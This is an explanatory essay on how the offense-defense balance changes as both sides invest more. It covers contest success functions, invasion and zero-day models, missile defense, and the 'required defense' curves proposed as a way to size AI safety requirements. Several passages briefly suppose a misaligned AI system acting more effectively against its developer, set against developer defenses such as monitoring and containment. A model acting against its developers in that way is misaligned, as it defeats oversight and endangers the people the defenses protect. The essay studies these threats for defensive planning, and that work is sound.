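# How the Offense-Defense Balance Scales with Investment, and What It Implies for AI Safety Requirements

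## What the offense-defense balance is and what it means for it to scale

The offense-defense balance is the relative ease of carrying out an attack and of defending against it. The term comes from security studies, the academic study of war and the threat of war. Scholars first applied it to armies and territory, and later to missiles, terrorism and computer networks. Most of them study which side has the advantage at a given time. Fewer study how the advantage changes when both sides spend more. For example, invasion might get easier or harder if two neighbouring countries each double their armies, and more or fewer attacks might succeed if hackers and the companies they target both double their efforts. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) was the first general treatment of this question. It uses "scaling" to mean how the balance changes as investment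 in a conflict grows.

People who plan AI safety work face the same kind of question. As AI systems become more capable, people who want to misuse them can do more damage, and so could a misaligned system, meaning one that pursues aims its developers did not intend. Developers' defenses also improve, partly because developers use AI themselves. Knowing who is ahead today is not enough to tell whether safety effort must grow faster than capability or can grow more slowly, because that depends on how the offense-defense balance scales.

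AI also makes scaling more pressing than it was for earlier military technology. A new technology can open a new form of conflict, as computer networks did, or change the terms of an old one, as machine guns and barbed wire did before the First World War. It can also let both sides put more resources into the same kind of conflict. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that scholars understandably neglected this last effect, because technology does not multiply soldiers very directly. Running another copy of a program, by contrast, costs little, and the cost falls as computing gets cheaper. For either side, a tool that finds twice as many software flaws per hour has much the same effect as a doubled budget. AI may change the terms of a conflict at the same time, and a result about scaling does not cover that change.

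### Definitions of the balance

Robert Jervis, the American political scientist whose 1978 article started most of the modern discussion, described the balance in two ways. The first is whether a state has to spend more or less than a dollar on defense to offset each dollar its rival spends on attacking forces. The second is whether it is better, with the forces both sides already have, to strike first or to wait. The two often favor the same side, but they can differ. For example, two rival air forces may each cost about as much to build as to stop, yet either could still gain enormously by bombing the other's planes on the ground first.

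Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann, in a 1998 article on how to measure the offense-defense balance, proposed treating first-strike advantage as a separate concept. Garfinkel and Dafoe follow them, and the separation is useful for studying scaling. Surprise and readiness can change the reward for moving first without any change in budgets, so a measure that combined first-strike advantage with the balance could change for reasons unrelated to spending. Timing matters for AI, where some failures may leave no second try, but the measures below concern only how effective investment is.

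Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, uses "offense-defense balance" to mean the relative ease of aggression and of defense against aggression. Conquest is almost never easier than defense, so he uses "offense dominant" to mean only that offense is easier than usual. He suggests measuring the balance by either the probability that a determined aggressor could conquer a state with comparable resources or the resource advantage that an aggressor needs for a given chance of conquest. Both measures reappear below in mathematical form.

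Van Evera's larger thesis, that war is far more likely when conquest is easy, remains in dispute. Lynn-Jones (2001), in *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*, lists critics who tested versions of the theory against the outcomes of battles and the frequency of wars and found no support. The question of scaling does not depend on that dispute, because it requires only the concept of the balance. The balance is separate from which side is stronger. A rich state may overrun a poor one even where each dollar spent on defense offsets three dollars spent on attack.

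The best-known measure of the offense-defense balance, which Sean Lynn-Jones defined in 1995, is the ratio of offensive to defensive investment that an attacker needs to win. If a state must invest $3 million to successfully attack a state that invests $1 million, the balance is 3:1.

Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that this definition assumes a single ratio decides every contest, whatever its size, which is a strong assumption. If the balance is 3:1, then 3 million against 1 million must end the same way as 3 billion against 1 billion, so the balance cannot scale. Glaser and Kaufmann avoided this problem, apparently without drawing attention to it, by comparing the cost of the forces the attacker requires with the cost of the forces the defender *has deployed*. This ties the ratio to a particular level of defense, so it can be 3:1 at one level and 5:1 at another.

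The older literature came close to the question of scaling in a thought experiment from Lynn-Jones's 2001 paper. He imagines yearly exercises at the US Army's training center at Fort Irwin, California. The commander of the defense gets a fixed sum to spend on troops and weapons. The exercise is repeated with more and more money for the commander of the offense until the offense wins every time, or in some fixed share of trials such as 70 or 90 percent. The sum the attacker needed is the balance for that year. In a footnote he adds that one might run the exercise with brigades and with divisions to see whether the balance varies with the size of the force, and that the results could then be averaged. A study of scaling needs the difference between the brigade and division results, which averaging removes. Lynn-Jones was instead interested in comparing one year's technology with the next.

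Both ratio definitions also simplify by assuming that an attack either succeeds or fails, and that the investments determine which. This may be reasonable for the conquest of a country, but it fits poorly with hacking another country's power grid to disrupt it, where an attack can succeed partially or only with some probability.

### Contest success functions and the two measures

A more general description starts from three quantities. Let $A$ be the attacker's investment, $D$ the defender's investment and $S$ the success of the attack. A contest success function, a tool that economists use to study competition and conflict, gives the success that an attacker can expect for any pair of investments:

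$$E[S] = F(A, D)$$

Here $E[S]$ is the expected value of $S$, its average over chance. We can define success in different ways. For an invasion, $S$ might be the area captured, the economic value of that area, or 1 for victory and 0 for defeat.

Investment can also be measured in more than one way. $A$ and $D$ may stand for resources such as dollars, capabilities such as the number of armored divisions, or the utility each side gives up by investing. Garfinkel and Dafoe find that no measure is best for every purpose. Utility matters most for strategy but is hard to observe, while dollars are easy to count but may need extra assumptions before they can be used in the theory. The choice matters for AI because when a better model makes every hour of an attacker's work more productive, $A$ rises if it is measured in capabilities, even if the attacker's budget doesn't change.

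The form of $F$ that scholars have studied most may be the one that economists call the Tullock function, described in *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a survey of games in which rivals divide resources among several contests. In the notation used here it is

$$F(A, D) = \frac{A}{A + D}$$

An attacker who invests 3 against 1 gets 3/4 of what is at stake, and so does an attacker who invests 6 against 2. This is a graded version of Lynn-Jones's assumption that only the ratio of investments matters. The survey recommends the function for problems such as cybersecurity investment, where success comes in degrees and each extra unit of effort brings a little less than the one before. But using it for a single contest assumes that the balance stays the same when both sides increase their investment by the same factor, and that assumption needs to be justified.

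With $F$ in hand, Garfinkel and Dafoe define two measures of the balance, both of them functions of what the defender invests. They call the first the *ratio-for-success*. Fix a level of expected success $S^*$, find the smallest investment that gets the attacker there, and divide the defender's investment by it:

$$R_{S^*}(D) = \frac{D}{\min\{A : F(A, D) = S^*\}}$$

Defense stands on top here, the reverse of the older 3:1 convention, so that a larger number means an easier attack. The other measure, *success-from-a-ratio*, turns the question around. Fix a ratio $R^*$ of defensive to offensive investment, and ask how well the attacker does:

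$$F_{R^*}(D) = F\left(\frac{D}{R^*}, D\right)$$

With $R^* = 1$ the two sides invest equally, and the measure becomes a general version of Van Evera's "comparable resources".

For example, suppose the attacker's chance of success is $A/(A + D^2)$, so that defensive investment counts for more as it grows. The table gives the ratio-for-success for an even chance ($S^* = 1/2$) and the success-from-a-ratio for equal investment ($R^* = 1$).

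| Defender invests | Attacker needs for an even chance | Ratio-for-success | Attacker's chance at equal investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 64 | 0.125 | 0.11 |

In the second row, the defender invests 2 and the attacker must invest 4 to have an even chance of success, so the ratio-for-success is 2/4. If the attacker invests only 2, the chance of success is 2/(2 + 4), or one third. Each time the defender's investment doubles, the ratio-for-success halves and the chance of success at equal investment falls. Under the Tullock function, the ratio would be 1 and the chance at equal investment would be 0.50 in every row.

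### Offensive, defensive and OD-scaling

A measure that rises with $D$ undergoes *offensive scaling*, which means growth helps the attacker. A measure that falls with $D$, as both do in the table, undergoes *defensive scaling*. The pattern that has attracted the most interest is *offensive-then-defensive scaling*, or *OD-scaling*, in which growth helps the attacker while investment is low and the defender once it is high enough. Garfinkel and Dafoe find this pattern in simple models of ground invasions and of the search for unknown software flaws. The two measures usually scale in similar ways, so following one of them is often enough.

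Their simplest illustration is a wall along a border. Since the attacker can send its whole force through any gap, a wall along the entire border is far more than twice as good as a wall along half of it. As an invented example, suppose the border has 100 stretches, and one unit of money either walls off one stretch or pays for one company of soldiers. Any number of companies can walk through a gap, but the finished wall keeps them all out until there are 1,000, when the first gets through. Further spending strengthens the wall in proportion.

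If both sides spend 20, the attacker gets 20 companies across. If both spend 50, it gets 50 across, so up to this point growth has helped the attacker. If both spend 100 or more, the wall is complete and nobody gets through. The ratio-for-success for a single company follows the same pattern, but changes more sharply. At a defensive investment of 50, one company is enough and the ratio is 50/1. At 100, the attacker needs 1,000 companies and the ratio is 100/1,000. Doubling defensive spending has made the attack 500 times harder by this measure.

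France before the Second World War is a historical parallel. The Maginot Line, a string of fortifications along part of France's eastern border, did not extend along the border with Belgium, and the German plan of 1940 took advantage of the gap. Cost seems to have been a significant factor in France's decision not to extend the line. Garfinkel and Dafoe infer that the defense would plausibly have done better if both sides had had twice the resources. This is a guess about a hypothetical war, so it illustrates the mechanism but does little to prove it.

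The wall also shows why the balance at one level of spending is a poor guide to the balance at the next. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), which models the race between offensive and defensive AI in cybersecurity, describes a case that runs the other way. It measures the balance as the ratio of the insecurity added by one more unit of attack to the insecurity removed by one more unit of defense, so a value below 1 favors the defender. In the model, part of the attacker's return is zero when the defender has spent nothing and grows as the defender spends more. A defender can therefore begin with the advantage and lose it by investing. The measure describes only one point at a time, and where the two sides end up also depends on their costs and on how each responds to the other.

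Judging success from the ratio of the two sides' investments assumes that those investments grow together, so OD-scaling does not describe cases where only one side invests heavily. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on organizations that lag behind in cybersecurity, stresses that companies must actually invest in defense for the finding that high investment favors defense to be relevant. An attacker who spends something against a defender who spends nothing has the advantage under any model.

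### Required defense

For someone who has to protect something, the natural question runs from the attacker to the defender: given an attacker of this size, how much defense is enough? The *required defense* is the smallest defensive investment that keeps attack success at or below a chosen level:

$$D^*(A) = \min\{D : F(A, D) \le S^*\}$$

This curve gives the same information as the ratio-for-success, but in the form a defender needs. In the table above, the first column gives $D^*$ for each attacker investment in the second, at a threshold of one half. An attacker who invests 4 requires a defense of 2, and one who invests 64 requires a defense of 8, so the required defense grows fourfold when the attacker's investment grows sixteenfold. Under the Tullock function with the same threshold, the required defense would also grow sixteenfold. For the wall, if not even one company may get through,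 the required defense is 100 against any force from 1 company to 999.

The threshold $S^*$ is a judgment about tolerable harm that cannot be derived mathematically. A bank may accept that a few fraudulent emails in a thousand fool someone, but nobody would accept that rate for attempts to build a biological weapon. Lowering $S^*$ raises the curve and, in some contests, also changes its shape.

$D^*(A)$ also does not predict what a defender will spend. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models a defender that invests first and an attacker that responds. The defender chooses the investment that minimizes the cost of defense plus the remaining expected loss from attacks. Even when enough investment would remove the attacker's incentive, it may cost more than the loss it prevents, and a defender who considers only its own costs will then invest less than that.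 The gap between required and actual defense should be wider where much of the damage falls on other people, as it would with many misuses of AI.

From here on, an "AI safety requirement" means the shape of $D^*(A)$ as AI capability rises. The curve may rise in proportion to capability, more slowly, or faster, or it may level off once the defender has covered every possible point of attack. For the developer of an AI model, $D$ includes the training, filters and monitoring that keep the model from helping with harmful requests, and the work of detecting and containing a misaligned system. $A$ is harder to define because a more capable model can make a malicious user more dangerous, strengthen the developer's own defenses and, if it is misaligned, act more effectively against its developer.

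## Two models in which growth helps the attacker first and the defender later

The border wall example showed roughly why growth might help an attacker first and a defender later. Garfinkel and Dafoe develop this idea in two models, one of a ground invasion and one of the search for unknown software flaws. Both are simple enough to calculate by hand, so it is easy to see which assumptions produce the result.

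### The invasion model

An attacker tries to move troops into a defender's territory. The defender keeps most of its forces close to the border, so the attacker has to break through the line somewhere. The success of the attack, $S$, is the size of the force that gets through. This is a proxy for the attacker's actual goals, since a larger force behind the line can usually capture more ground and attack the remaining defenders from the side or rear.

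Garfinkel and Dafoe start from two standard ideas in military studies. The first is that defenders have an advantage where the forces meet, partly because advancing troops are easier to hit than troops behind cover. The attacker therefore needs more troops than the defender at the point of the breakthrough, and a long-standing rule of thumb is three to one. The second is that only so many troops can usefully fight in one place, because crowded troops slow each other down, risk hitting one another and are easier targets for artillery.

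Let $N$ be the number of points where the attacker might strike, $B$ the ratio of troops it needs to break through at a point, and $M$ the largest useful force at a point. Garfinkel and Dafoe then make four simplifying assumptions:

- All points are alike.
- No reinforcements arrive during the battle.
- To break through at a point, the attacker must destroy every defender there, and each side's losses grow in proportion to the size of the other's force.
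- The defender cannot tell where the attack will come, and both sides place their forces as well as they can given that fact.

Under these assumptions the defender spreads its forces evenly along the front, and the attacker fills as many points as it can up to the limit $M$. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own plan. The expected size of the force that breaks through is

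$$E[S] = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max\left\{0,\; a_i - B \cdot \min\left\{M, \frac{D}{N}\right\}\right\}$$

$$a_i = \max\{0,\, \min\{M,\, A - M(i-1)\}\}$$

Here $a_i$ is the force the attacker sends to point $i$. The attacker sends $M$ to each point in turn until its troops run out. The defender has the smaller of $D/N$ and $M$ at every point. The attacker loses $B$ units for each unit of defenders it destroys, and whatever remains of its force gets through.

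Garfinkel and Dafoe's graphs use 10 points, a breakthrough ratio of 2 and a maximum concentration of 1. The table applies the formula with these values to cases where both sides have the same total force.

| Force on each side | Defenders at each point | Attacker's loss at each point it strikes | Force that gets through there | Points the attacker strikes | Total that breaks through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
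| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

As the forces grow, the attacker can strike more points, but less of its force survives at each one. At low levels the extra points matter more, and at high levels the extra losses do. (Between whole numbers the total dips slightly, because a half-filled group may not be strong enough to get through.)

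When the defender has more than 5 units, an attacker of any size fails, because breaking through would take more than 1 unit at a point and no more than 1 can usefully fight there. In general, this threshold is $D = NM/B$. A front twice as long needs twice the force, while a breakthrough ratio of 3 instead of 2 would lower the threshold from 5 to about 3.3.

The ratio-for-success has the same shape. An attacker needs a force of 1.4 to get one unit through a defense of 1, 1.8 for a defense of 2, 2.8 for 3, 5 for 4, and 10 for 4.5. The ratio of defense to attack therefore rises from 0.71 to 1.11, then falls to 1.07, 0.80 and 0.45. No attacker can get a unit through a defense stronger than 4.5.

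### Normandy and the Maginot Line

Garfinkel and Dafoe use the 1944 Allied landings in Normandy as an example. A long Allied disinformation campaign kept the German military uncertain about where the landings would come, so it had to spread its forces among many plausible sites. The Allies therefore had far more troops than the Germans at the beaches they chose. They still struggled and took several times as many casualties as the Germans, because landing from the sea is difficult. They also seem to have come close to the limit on how many troops they could usefully concentrate, with congestion on Sword Beach in particular, even though they used five beaches and landed in several waves.

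With much larger forces on both sides, the Germans could have defended every site they thought plausible. With much smaller forces, the Allies might not have landed enough troops to achieve anything on the mainland. Normandy shows that uncertainty, local advantage and crowding, the parts of the model, exist in real wars, but it can't show that the balance would have shifted as the model predicts, because those larger and smaller battles never happened.

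The Maginot Line is a weaker illustration than it first appears. In the late 1930s, the British military writer Basil Liddell Hart argued that Poland had too few troops for the length of its border, but that France held its own border densely enough to be safe from invasion. Both countries fell. According to Biddle, Gray and colleagues (1991), in *Defense at Low Force Levels*, the apparent failure of his predictions damaged the reputation of his prewar work. They also note that the French underestimated how suitable the Ardennes forest was for an attack, as the Americans did in 1944. A defender who misjudges part of its border may leave that part thinly defended no matter how much it can spend. This can't happen in the model, because all points are alike and the defender knows them all.

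### The force-to-space debate

The idea that a long border needs some minimum number of troops is older than Garfinkel and Dafoe's work. Biddle and colleagues trace it back to the 1830s. Before the First World War, officers such as Wilhelm Balck and Jean Colin concluded that a frontal assault could no longer succeed against machine guns and rapid-fire artillery. An attacker had to find a flank or a gap, so these officers calculated how many men per meter a defender needed to leave neither. In 1960 Liddell Hart proposed that a continuous front could hold unless the attacker had more than a three-to-one advantage, but that below a minimum ratio of troops to space even a modest attack could succeed. By the late 1980s most estimates put the minimum at about one division for every 25 to 30 kilometers, and NATO treated this as a lower limit when it negotiated cuts to its forces in Europe.

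Biddle and colleagues, at the US Institute for Defense Analyses, built a much more detailed model to test this belief. In their model, the attacker concentrates at a point the defender does not know in advance and tries to break through before the defender's reserves arrive. The terrain limits how many attackers can join the first assault, much as $M$ does in the simpler model, so when both armies grow, the first assault stays the same size but meets a stronger defense. The model also includes artillery, barriers, counterattacks and the depth of the defense, and it measures success by the ground the attacker takes and keeps.

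The result is OD-scaling. On a front of 850 kilometers with equal forces, the attacker's gains rise until each side has roughly 10,000 to 15,000 armored vehicles (counting a tank, or a carrier with its infantry, as one vehicle), then fall slowly as the forces grow. Biddle and colleagues found no threshold at which a defense suddenly starts to work, and they concluded that the minimum ratio of troops to space depends on the attacker's size and on both sides' weapons and tactics.

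The ratio between the two armies can also matter more than their size. In the model, an attacker with a two-to-one advantage over a defender with 50,000 vehicles gains about 100 kilometers. If negotiators cut both armies to 25,000 vehicles, the gain would fall below 50 kilometers, even though the defender would have half as many vehicles to cover the same border.

These results assume that the defender adapts its deployment to the size of its force. With few troops, its best plan is a deep defense with large reserves and frequent counterattacks. With many, it should put most of its forces near the border. Biddle and colleagues also calculated what happens if the defender keeps roughly the depth that suits a force of 45,000 vehicles. Once its force falls below about 40,000, the attacker breaks through every time, until both armies are too small to matter. This is close to the sudden collapse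 that the public debate had predicted. The contest success function does not show this collapse because it assumes that both sides use their forces as well as they can. The team tested its assumptions against a detailed combat simulation, not against real wars.

### The zero-day model

A zero day is a software vulnerability known to an attacker but not to the defender. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli cyberattack on an Iranian nuclear facility, used four of them in the Windows operating system. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's second model, the defender represents everyone with an interest in fixing a system's flaws. $S$ is the number of zero days the attacker acquires in a given period, and $A$ and $D$ are the effort the attacker and defender each put into looking for flaws.

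Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that the system has $N$ vulnerabilities and that nobody adds new ones during the period. Each unit of effort finds one on average until none are left. They also assume that what one side finds has no connection with what the other finds. The expected number of zero days is then

$$E[S] = \min\{N, A\} \cdot \frac{N - \min\{N, D\}}{N}$$

The first term is the number of flaws the attacker finds. The fraction is the share of all flaws that the defender has missed, which is also the chance that the defender has missed any particular flaw the attacker found. For example, if there are 10 flaws and each side finds 3, each of the attacker's flaws has a 7 in 10 chance of being a zero day, so the attacker can expect 2.1 zero days.

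The table shows the results for 10 flaws when both sides make the same effort. The last column measures success differently, as the chance that the attacker has at least one zero day, assuming each side finds exactly the number of flaws expected from its effort.

| Effort on each side | Expected zero days | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 2.5 | more than 0.99 |
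| 7 | 2.1 | 0.99 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

Success peaks at 2.5 when each side finds half of the flaws, and it falls to zero when the defender finds them all. The ratio-for-success for one expected zero day also peaks at a defensive effort of 5. An attacker needs an effort of only 2 to expect one zero day against that defense, but it must find all ten flaws against a defense of 9.

The last column is the better measure for an attacker who needs only one way in, and it is much less encouraging for the defender. The attacker's chance of having at least one zero day stays at 90 percent or higher until the defender finds the last flaw. This is still OD-scaling, but nearly all of the defensive part comes at the end. In the invasion model, the defender can stop every attack by holding each point at half of the maximum concentration, because it has a two-to-one advantage wherever it fights.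 Searching half of a software system gives no such protection, because any flaw the defender has not found remains open to the attacker.

### Rescorla's argument that finding flaws hardly helps

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla (2004) questioned whether defenders gain from looking for flaws. He pointed out that a flaw harms nobody until an attacker learns of it. If a defender finds a flaw and tells no one, an attacker can learn of it only by finding it independently. If this seldom happens, attackers would never have used most of the flaws that defenders find, so finding them prevents few attacks. Announcing them may even help attackers by telling them where to look.

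Rescorla also looked for signs that this work makes software better. If defenders were using up a limited supply of flaws, they should find fewer over time, but his data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery in a given piece of software over long periods. Garfinkel and Dafoe read the argument as implying that scaling strongly favors the attacker, because the attacker's effort produces zero days and the defender's effort removes hardly any.

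The weak point is the chance of rediscovery. When Rescorla announced the paper on a security mailing list, Cramer (2004) objected that the analysis assumes this chance is very low. In another discussion, a correspondent said that other people were often likely to find the same bugs he did. Rescorla answered that independent rediscovery was an open question that nobody had studied enough. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) thought the best analysis to that point, a 2017 RAND Corporation study, supported Rescorla's assumption without settling the matter.

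Garfinkel and Dafoe answer that Rescorla could be right about low levels of effort and wrong about high ones. The chance that the defender has also found any given flaw equals the share of all flaws that the defender has found, so it is low only while that share is small. Suppose a system has 10,000 flaws and each side finds 100. The attacker can expect 99 zero days, because the defender's work has removed only one. If both sides double their effort, the attacker can expect 196, nearly twice as many, which is the situation Rescorla describes. But if each side finds 5,000 flaws, the defender's work removes half of the attacker's finds, and a further doubling removes them all.

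This answer works in principle, but only if the supply of flaws is limited and the defender can find most of them. *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) estimated how quickly flaws run out in OpenBSD, an open-source operating system. Ozment's later work with Stuart Schechter, on a larger data set, showed that they do run out, but that the decline starts later and is slower than he first estimated. This is some evidence that the supply is limited, but it also suggests that defenders can spend years on the part of the curve where Rescorla's argument holds.

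### Four conditions that produce the pattern

Garfinkel and Dafoe explain why the two models agree by treating them as cases of a more general one. The general model has an attack surface, the set of all points where an attack could occur. Each side's investment gives it some coverage of each point, up to a maximum. In the invasion model, coverage means troops at a place on the front, and in the software model it means knowing about a flaw. A local contest success function gives the result at each point, and another function combines these results into the success of the whole attack. Together, four conditions are enough to produce OD-scaling.

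*Local defense superiority* means that an attack on a point achieves roughly nothing if the defender covers that point as fully as possible. Without this property, attacks can succeed even when the defender fully covers every point. If $B$ in the invasion example were 0.5, attackers could beat a defending force up to twice their own size. With 10 units on each side, both would fill the whole front and 5 units would still get through. As both sides increased their investment equally, the attacker's success would rise to that level and stay there.

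*Defensive saturation* means that above some level of investment, the defender covers every point fully. Together with local defense superiority, it drives the attacker's success back to zero. Saturation requires a finite attack surface and a defender who can reach all of it by spending more.

Growth helps the attacker at low investment because of *gap exploitation*. At some level below saturation, the attacker's coverage must exceed the defender's at one or more points by enough to gain something there. If a breakthrough in the invasion example took ten times as many troops as the defender had, an attacker with an equal army could never break through, and growth would not help the attacker at any level.

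The last condition, *aggregative success*, is that the attack fails overall if it fails at every point and achieves something if it succeeds at even one. A burglar who needs one open window meets this condition, but a thief who needs keys from two different safes does not, because opening only one safe gains the thief nothing.

Without investment there is no attack, so the attacker's success starts at zero. Gap exploitation and aggregative success make it positive at some higher level of investment, and the other conditions bring it back to about zero once the defender reaches saturation. This proves that a turning point exists, but not that it is anywhere near a level of investment people can afford. In the example with 10,000 flaws, the turning point comes when each side finds 5,000, so if they never find that many, growth only helps the attacker. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary,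 so a conflict that fails one of them could still show this pattern for another reason.

### Missiles and drone swarms

Missile defense shows what happens when saturation fails. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider a warship that fires missiles to shoot down incoming ones. The points of attack are the paths a missile could take to reach the ship. Local defense superiority holds because a missile that the ship destroys can't hit it. Aggregative success also holds because even a single hit counts toward the attacker's success. Gaps exist because defensive missiles sometimes miss.

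Alan Washburn and Moshe Kress, in a textbook on combat modeling, describe a simple version in which the defender divides its missiles evenly among the incoming ones. Each defensive missile hits its target with probability $P$, and each attacking missile that survives hits the ship with probability $Q$. If the attacker fires $A$ missiles and the defender $D$, the expected number of hits is

$$E[S] = Q \cdot A \cdot (1 - P)^{D/A}$$

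The formula holds when $D/A$ is a whole number. If $P$ and $Q$ are both one half and each side fires 10 missiles, about 5 get past the defense and 2.5 hit the ship. If each side fires 100 instead, about 25 hit. Firing two defensive missiles at each incoming one halves the hits, to 1.25 in the small battle and 12.5 in the large one. For any fixed ratio of defense to attack, the number of hits rises in proportion to the number of missiles.

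The share of attacking missiles that hit stays the same, at one in four when the sides are equal, so by that measure the balance does not change with investment. But a ship can survive only so many hits, so whether it sinks depends on the number of hits. The same choice between measuring the share and measuring the number comes up wherever a defense stops a fixed share of attempts and the number of attempts grows.

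To reach saturation, the ship would have to fill the air around it with so many missiles that every path led to a collision. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that this is possible even with an unlimited supply, because the defender's missiles would interfere with and destroy one another. A real ship can also store and launch only a limited number. They conclude that missile defense probably scales offensively at every level of investment.

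Garfinkel and Dafoe leave the case of drone swarms undecided. An attacker sends many drones to get close enough to a target to damage it, and the defender sends drones to stop them. This was speculative when they wrote in 2019, and the only military swarms they knew to be in development, such as the Pentagon's Perdix drones, were not designed to carry munitions. The contest resembles missile defense, except that drones can coordinate their movements closely, hover in one area and deal with several attackers one after another. A defender might therefore be able to fill the space around a target with drones, which it can't do with missiles.

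Garfinkel and Dafoe call it plausible but far from certain that swarm defense will show OD-scaling. Larger swarms would help the attacker at first whether or not it does. The question matters less if defenders turn out to rely on guns or other weapons instead of drones.

### What changes when the assumptions are relaxed

In an appendix, Garfinkel and Dafoe relax the assumptions of each model. They add reinforcements and a more realistic rule for losses to the invasion model, and correlated discoveries and diminishing returns on effort to the software model. They find that reasonable changes do not remove the basic mechanism. The changes can move the turning point or lengthen the decline, which matters to anyone funding the defense.

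For example, suppose that searching has diminishing returns because each unit of effort turns up one of the 10 flaws at random, including ones the searcher has already found. When both sides put in equal effort, the attacker's expected number of zero days still peaks at about 2.5, but at about 7 units of effort each instead of 5. At 10 units, where the original model gives zero, the attacker still has 2.3. The number falls to 1.1 at 20 units and 0.4 at 30, but never reaches zero. Growth still helps the attacker first and the defender later, but a defender who needs to keep the attacker near zero has to put in several times as much effort as in the original model.

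The defender benefits when both sides tend to find the same flaws. If both ran the same tool and it always found flaws in the same order, a defender who matched the attacker's effort would leave it with no zero days at any level of investment. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that highly optimized tools may find more similar flaws than people do. In the short run, better tools for both sides would therefore act like a larger investment, which helps the attacker at low levels, but might also make discoveries more alike, which helps the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe call the net effect ambiguous and say that data on how much the tools' findings overlap would help settle it.

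New flaws are a harder problem because developers keep changing their software, and each change can add vulnerabilities. Even a defender who has found nearly every flaw must keep searching to stay at that level. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the long run would decisively favor defense if tools let defenders find large majorities of the flaws in their systems faster than new ones appear. Saturation therefore depends on both rates, and a large budget does not guarantee that defenders will find flaws fast enough.

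Both models also treat a conflict as a single round in which each side commits everything at once, so they leave out reinforcements, further waves of attackers, and a second salvo against a ship that has used up its own missiles. Biddle and colleagues' model does follow a battle over time, and its result has the same general shape, which is some reassurance about invasions. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect that adding rounds would not usually change the pattern in the other cases either, but they call this a hypothesis they have not explored in depth.

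## How much defense is needed as the attacker grows

The required defense, $D^*(A)$, is the value of $D$ at which the attacker's success in a contest success function equals the most the defender will tolerate. The functions in this section come from published work, but the works that define them do not solve for $D^*(A)$, so the curves are new calculations. They use example values, such as 10 flaws in a program or an interceptor that hits half the time.

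The table gives the defense required against attackers of 2, 8 and 64 units. A unit is a block of troops in one row and a guessed key in another, so it makes sense to compare how fast the required defense grows in each row, but not which row requires the least.

| Contest | Attack success tolerated | $D^*(A)$ | $A = 2$ | $A = 8$ | $A = 64$ | Field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invasion across 10 points | No troops get through | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | Holding a border |
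| Search for 10 software flaws | One expected zero day | $10 - 10/A$, at most 9 | 5 | 8.75 | 9 | Software security |
| Guessing a key of $D$ bits | 10% chance | $\log_2(10A)$ | 4.3 | 6.3 | 9.3 | Encryption |
| Difference form | 10% chance | $A + 2.2$ | 4.2 | 10.2 | 66.2 | Battles between armies |
| Ratio form | 10% chance | $9A$ | 18 | 72 | 576 | Lobbying and lawsuits |
| Missile salvo | One expected hit | $A \log_2 A$ | 2 | 24 | 384 | Missile defense |
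| AI-aided hacking, no erosion | Same breach probability as at the start | $\sqrt{1+A} - 1$ | 0.7 | 2 | 7.1 | Network security |
| AI-aided hacking, with erosion | Same breach probability as at the start | $(\sqrt{1+A} - 1)(1+A)$ | 2.2 | 18 | 459 | Network security, drone jamming |

When the attacker grows 32-fold, from 2 units to 64, the required defense stays the same in the invasion model, roughly doubles for an encryption key, and grows 32-fold under the ratio form. It grows 192-fold for missiles and more than 200-fold in the last row.

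### Ceilings

In the zero-day model with 10 flaws, an attacker that finds $A$ of them can expect $A(10 - D)/10$ zero days. If the defender accepts one, then

$$D^* = 10 - \frac{10}{A} \quad \text{for } 1 \le A \le 10$$

An attacker that finds one flaw requires no defense, because it can't expect more than one zero day. Once it finds all 10, the required defense stays at 9 no matter how much more the attacker spends, because there are no flaws left to find.

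The required defense gets close to its ceiling while the attacker is still small, and after that the attacker's growth adds little to it. If a system has $N$ flaws, the attacker finds $A$ of them, and the defender tolerates $S^*$ expected zero days, the defender has to find $N(1 - S^*/A)$ flaws. For example, if a system has 10,000 flaws and the attacker finds 100, the defender has to find 9,900 to keep the attacker to one expected zero day. Even a defender that tolerates 50 has to find 5,000.

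The ceiling also depends on how searching works. In the variant with diminishing returns, where searchers can find flaws they already know, the ceiling rises from 9 to about 22. If the defender also tolerates only a tenth of a zero day, it rises to about 44, compared with 9.9 in the original model.

In the invasion model, a defending force of 5 stops an attacker of any size, and only attackers smaller than 1 unit can be stopped with less. The required defense levels off because the model caps the number of troops that can usefully fight in one place. If better coordination allowed twice as many attackers to fight at a point, the required defense would double to 10. In Biddle and colleagues' more detailed model, by contrast, a larger attacker keeps gaining ground against the same defense. For ground war, it is therefore safer to expect the required defense to grow more slowly as the attacker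 grows than to expect it to stop growing.

### Ratios and differences

Many contests have no finite set of points to cover. Economists who study lobbying and lawsuits usually assume that what counts is the ratio of the two sides' efforts. Jack Hirshleifer, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, compared this assumption with its main rival. In the notation used here, the ratio form in Hirshleifer (1989), *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, is

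$$F(A, D) = \frac{A^m}{A^m + D^m}$$

The number $m$, which he calls the mass effect parameter, sets how strongly an advantage in effort turns into an advantage in results. Solving for the required defense gives

$$D^* = A \left(\frac{1}{S^*} - 1\right)^{1/m}$$

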